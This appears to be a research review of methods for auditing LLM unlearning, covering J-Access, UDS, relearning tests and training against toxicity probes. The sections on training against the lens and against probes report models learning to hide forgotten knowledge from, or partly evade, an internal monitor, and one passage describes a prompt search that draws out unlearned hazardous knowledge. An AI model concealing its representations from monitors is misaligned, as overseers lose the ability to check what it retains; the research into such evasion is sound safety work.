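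The rankings may not hold for other kinds of model either. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) used the same two standards to compare 13 tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which takes images as well as text. BLEU, a simple measure of word overlap, came first. A version of ROUGE came second, but ordinary ROUGE ranked 17th of 20 in the comparison by Lee, Kim and Jo.

### Translating middle layers into words

*Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a check on UDS by a different team. The team used its own test, J-Access, to audit 398 unlearned models that Dorna and colleagues had released. J-Access looks for the forgotten author's name among the words that a model's middle layers could lead it to say.

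The logit lens would be the simplest way to look for those words, but it reads every layer as if they all used the same coordinates. The Jacobian lens first estimates what the later layers would do to the state. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, which here record how much each coordinate of a later state changes when a coordinate of the middle-layer state changes slightly. The lens averages these slopes over ordinary text:

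$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{average}_{q \,\ge\, p}\; \frac{\partial h_{T,q}}{\partial h_{\ell,p}}, \qquad z = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_{\ell,p}).$$

Here $h_{\ell,p}$ is the state at layer $\ell$ and position $p$, and $T$ is the later layer. The average includes later positions $q$ because the state at one position can affect words the model writes after it. $W_U$ is the output matrix, and $z$ gives every word in the vocabulary a score.

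If the later layers only swap two coordinates, their Jacobian is the matrix that swaps them, so the Jacobian lens turns the state (0.9, 0.3) into (0.3, 0.9) before decoding it. The logit lens would decode (0.9, 0.3) directly and could produce the wrong word.

*Silent Alarm* (2026) explains that a word near the top of the list is something the model could put into words later, not a prediction of the next token. The readout is also approximate, since it uses a single average matrix in place of many nonlinear layers. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) shows that the lens approximates the best linear readout, and the paper derives the errors that nonlinear layers and non-Gaussian activations introduce. The lens may miss a bypassed feature if the feature's information can reach the output only through a ReLU neuron that is inactive on nearly all ordinary text. Such a neuron has a slope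 of zero wherever it is inactive, so it contributes almost nothing to the average.

### From words to a score

J-Access uses questions that point to a forgotten author without naming them. Song and colleagues keep only the questions on which the audited model stays silent, meaning that its answer includes no part of the name. A question counts as accessible if part of the name appears among the lens's top ten words at any of the chosen layers and positions. Let $A$ be the share of accessible questions. The score places the unlearned model between the retain-only model and the original:

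$$\text{J-Access} = \frac{A_{\mathrm{unlearned}} - A_{\mathrm{retain}}}{A_{\mathrm{original}} - A_{\mathrm{retain}}}.$$

All three rates use the same questions. If the name is accessible on 48% of them in the unlearned model, 20% in the retain-only model and 60% in the original, the score is (48 − 20)/(60 − 20), or 0.7. A score of 0 means the unlearned model's rate equals the retain-only model's, and a score of 1 means it equals the original's, but scores can fall below 0 or above 1.

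Without the retain-only model, the 48% would be hard to interpret, because some names appear in the top ten by chance. As a further control, Song and colleagues tested made-up authors that no model had seen and found no signal. The results stayed stable when they fitted a new lens to the model after unlearning, so an outdated lens is unlikely to explain them.

Of the 398 models, 85% had a higher access rate than the retain-only model, and 73% had a significantly higher rate after correction for multiple testing. The second figure is more informative because about half of perfectly unlearned models would have a higher rate than the retain-only model by chance. The median score was 0.69.

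Results varied widely between training methods. All the models trained by ordinary fine-tuning to answer "I don't know" had higher access than the reference, with a median score of 1.00. They had learned not to give the name, but by this measure it was as accessible as before. The models trained with negative preference optimization (NPO) had a median score of 0.00, and only 46% of them exceeded the reference.

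J-Access and UDS gave mostly similar rankings of how much the models had forgotten, with a rank correlation of −0.72. The correlation is negative because a high UDS means more erasure, while a high J-Access means less. This is stronger evidence than agreement between two similar probes would be, since one test translates states into words and the other checks whether the original model can use them. However, both rely on the same kind of retain-only model, so a poor reference could distort both scores.

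### Predicting which models will recover

An audit is more useful if it predicts what a model will do later. Song and colleagues fine-tuned a sample of the unlearned models on questions about some of the forgotten authors, then tested them on the others. They counted an answer as revived if its overlap with the correct answer rose from less than half the original model's to at least half. They subtracted the share that also revived in the retain-only model after the same training.

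| What they correlated with J-Access | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Excess revival, all tested models | +0.35 |
| The same, controlling for forgetting and general ability | +0.33 |
| Excess revival, within each unlearning method | +0.45 |
| The same, counting words from the answer as well as the name | +0.71 |
| Training steps needed to recover | −0.70 |
| Excess revival, models that passed a standard forgetting test | +0.18 |

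Models with more access before relearning therefore tended to recover sooner. They also tended to recover more, but that relationship was weaker, and it was weakest among models that had passed the standard forgetting test. Those are the models for which a developer would most need an internal audit.

J-Access could not predict which facts would return. Given one fact that returned and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly 50.4% of the time in the analysis planned in advance, and 55.5% in another version. The probability that the model assigned to the correct answer before relearning did slightly better, at 58.2%. Adding J-Access to the output-based predictors improved the AUROC by only 0.0002.

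Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning often blocks a route that many facts share, that training on a few facts reopens it, and that events during that training determine which other facts return. This fits with bypassing, since one shift in the states could hide many facts at once. But the scores for single facts may also be too noisy to predict anything. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* reports that when its retrained reference models were rebuilt, about a tenth of the facts shifted by 0.93 nats or more, enough to multiply a probability by 2.5, so an apparent trace of one fact can be smaller than the difference between two equally valid references.

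### When the tests disagree

Even with a correlation of −0.72, the tests can disagree sharply about particular models. UNDIAL trains a model on its own predictions, altered to make the answers it should forget less likely. The UNDIAL model that Lee, Kim and Jo selected had a UDS of 0.871, close to complete erasure. The same model scored only 0.091 on a combined measure of membership inference, which tests whether someone can tell that a model trained on particular data. A score of 1 on that measure matches the retain-only model. The original model could no longer get the answers from the UNDIAL model's internal states, but the UNDIAL model's outputs still revealed what it had trained on. In the audit by Song and colleagues, UNDIAL models had a median J-Access of 0.88, which suggests little erasure, although these may not have been the same models.

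Recovery tests can also disagree with one another. *REBEL* (2026) uses an evolutionary search to find prompts that draw out forgotten information. On questions about hazardous knowledge, models unlearned with NPO and its variant SimNPO had similar forgetting scores and relearning curves, but the search succeeded 60% of the time against NPO and 33% against SimNPO. On TOFU the order reversed, with 36% for NPO and 60% for SimNPO. A model can resist recovery by fine-tuning but not by prompting, or the reverse, because fine-tuning changes the weights and prompting doesn't.

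Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, found that even the direction of a relationship can depend on the recovery method. They studied Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare, which models learn about in pretraining. For each question about a subject, they wrote a copy with the identifying names replaced, then subtracted the model's internal state on the copy from its internal state on the original. These differences should point in similar directions across questions if the model knows the subject, and scatter if it doesn't.

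One study applied five unlearning methods to three models and then tried to recover the knowledge. When the prompt included examples, more scatter went with less recovery (correlation −0.51). With steering, a related measure of scatter correlated positively with recovery (+0.48). The negative correlation is weak evidence, because average recovery from examples in the prompt was close to zero for every method. Still, a low score on an internal test may be a good sign that one recovery method will fail but a misleading sign about another.

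Tests can also agree for uninteresting reasons. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) compared a measure of internal change with relearning in 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had been made to unlearn hazardous knowledge. The correlation was 0.65, partly because some versions had barely changed and so had little to recover. Some heavily altered versions also recovered little, because unlearning had ruined their general abilities. Without a separate measurement on unrelated material, these versions would have looked resistant to relearning.

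### Training a model to pass the test

If J-Access indicates how easily knowledge returns, a developer might try to lower it directly. Song and colleagues did this by adding a term to the unlearning loss that penalized names the Jacobian lens could find. They used three random seeds for each penalty strength and compared the resulting models with models never trained against the lens. For two methods, they chose models that UDS rated as deeply or shallowly unlearned.

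| Model | J-Access | UDS | Revival after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.283 |
| Penalty of 5 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.347 |
| Penalty of 10 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.387 |
| Gradient difference, deep | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.025 |
| Gradient difference, shallow | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.800 |
| RMU, deep | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.000 |
| RMU, shallow | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.695 |
| DPO towards "I don't know" | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.020 |

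Among the models not trained against the lens, those with low J-Access also had high UDS and low revival. With the penalty, J-Access fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but revival rose from 0.283 to 0.387 and UDS barely changed. Song and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to hide the names from the lens.

Hiding explains why J-Access fell without a matching fall in revival, but not why revival rose. The penalty may have competed with the ordinary unlearning loss, but in that case UDS should have fallen. The penalty also lowered the score for general ability from 0.53 to 0.47.

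UDS gave similar scores to models that differed widely in how many answers came back. Lee, Kim and Jo suggest a UDS of 0.77 as the threshold for calling a model erased, because it best separated their models with and without the knowledge. The models with a penalty of 5 passed at 0.78, yet about a third of the tested answers came back. The DPO model scored 0.81, and only 2% came back. J-Access separates these two cases clearly, at 0.57 and 0.15, even after training against it.

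### Toxicity probes as a training signal

A probe can remain useful after it is used in training. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used toxicity probes in DPO on Gemma-3-1B. The model generated five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. A probe on layer 20 scored the replies, and DPO trained the model to prefer the reply with the lowest toxicity score over the one with the highest. Other versions used the average of ten probes or a classifier that used only the text.

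Afterwards, they tested probes that were not used in the training. They had fitted some to the original model, and they fitted others from scratch to the trained model.

| Judge used in DPO | Toxic replies | AUROC, earlier held-out probes | AUROC, newly fitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

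Before training, 23% of replies were toxic. Toxicity was still easy to read after DPO with probes, and somewhat harder after DPO with the text classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training favored keeping the features that separated preferred replies from rejected ones.

A simpler explanation is that this training put no direct pressure on the probes. Their scores determined which reply was preferred, but the DPO loss contains only output probabilities, so no gradient passed through a probe. In the J-Access experiment, the gradient passed through the lens and could change what the lens read. Wehner and Fritz also tried adding a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning, with the gradient passing through a frozen probe. That probe's AUROC ended at 0.942, compared with 0.974 after fine-tuning without the penalty, while new probes fitted to the penalized model reached 0.973. The penalty made the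 model partly evade the frozen probe, but toxicity stayed just as readable along slightly different directions.

The low score of 0.770 is also poor evidence that the text classifier removed toxic features. The earlier probes scored 0.866 on the same model, and when earlier probes beat a new one, the new one usually had too little training data. A model that writes fewer toxic replies also provides fewer examples for training a probe. Each toxicity rate comes from a single training run and 100 prompts, so the three methods differ by only a few replies.

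The high AUROC figures also don't show that DPO bypassed the features. The probes used the model's internal states, averaged over a finished reply, to predict whether that reply was toxic. A high AUROC therefore shows that these states differed between the toxic replies the model still produced and the clean ones, but not whether the mechanism for producing toxic text was still available when the model wrote a clean reply. Wehner and Fritz acknowledge that they can't tell whether training eliminated toxic reasoning or made the outputs clean while toxic representations remained.

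Updating the probe during training can prevent the model from merely evading it. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers trained two models that complied with harmful requests, passing the gradient through the probes. With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero but the models kept complying. When they kept refitting the probes, harmful compliance also fell. New linear probes still detected harmful text after training, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before.

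These probes read completions from a fixed dataset, so they show that the models could still recognise harmful text, which a developer may want. An edit that removes the directions behind refusal gave better evidence of a lasting change. It raised the harmfulness score of the standard Llama 3 8B model from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the probe-trained models' scores by at most 0.07. However, the probe-trained models rarely refused even before the edit. They turned harmful requests into harmless ones or wrote disrupted text, so there was little refusal to remove. Another edit or relearning might still restore the harmful behaviour.

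Song and colleagues detected their penalty's failure only because they also measured UDS and revival, neither of which was used in training. Any test used as a training target needs to be checked against measures that were not. Running more of the same test may not be enough, since training against a probe can also produce the reversed readouts that Rupa and Andy found.

### Behaviours without a retain-only model

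Both large comparisons rely on invented facts that a model learned through fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger suspect that such facts are easier to erase than knowledge from pretraining. Using invented facts also makes it easy to create a retain-only model, by fine-tuning the same starting model without them.

That reference covers only the fine-tuning data. *DecisionUnlearn-Bench* points out that a model made this way may still hold relevant information from pretraining. This hardly matters for an invented author, because the pretraining data contained nothing about them. It matters more if researchers fine-tune GPT-2 on extra toxic text and then try to remove the toxicity. A copy without the extra text would show how toxic GPT-2 was before the fine-tuning, not how a model that had never learned to be toxic would behave.

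To get a model that never learned what was removed, researchers would have to repeat pretraining on filtered text, which is expensive. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* filtered out medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous capabilities, because models large enough to show the dangerous ones were too expensive to train. Peleg and colleagues conclude that there is "no true oracle" for knowledge from pretraining. They instead compare how one model represents a real subject and an invented author, which serves as their example of ignorance. This comparison isn't available for toxicity, because there is no invented form of it that a model is sure not to know.

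The same measurements can support opposite conclusions depending on the reference model's score. Suppose someone adapts J-Access to toxicity by counting how often the lens finds an insult when the model writes a clean reply. The rate is 60% in the original model and 40% after DPO. If a model that never learned to be toxic would score 35%, because it still has to understand insults in the prompt, J-Access is 5/25, or 0.2, and most of the learned access is gone. If that model would score 5%, J-Access is 35/55, or 0.64, and most of the learned access remains.

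The true reference may also be close to the original. Toxicity probes worked almost equally well in the models that Li, Chen and colleagues pretrained with and without 4chan posts. In one comparison involving ordinary data deletion, *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) found little separation between original models and models retrained without the deleted data. J-Access divides by the difference between the original and the reference, so a small difference would make it very sensitive to noise.

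Preference training also has a different goal from unlearning. Yoon and colleagues argue that unlearning should not suppress an ability that the reference model has. A developer who trains a model against toxicity wants it to be less toxic than training on ordinary text would make it, so the best result may be a model much less toxic than the reference. J-Access would then be negative, and UDS would cap the score at 1, the same as for an exact match with the reference.

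When the ideal reference cannot be obtained, Yoon and colleagues recommend using the strongest available substitute and stating what it is. For toxicity, that could be a model pretrained on filtered text. Without any substitute, the second stage of UDS can still rank detoxified models against one another.
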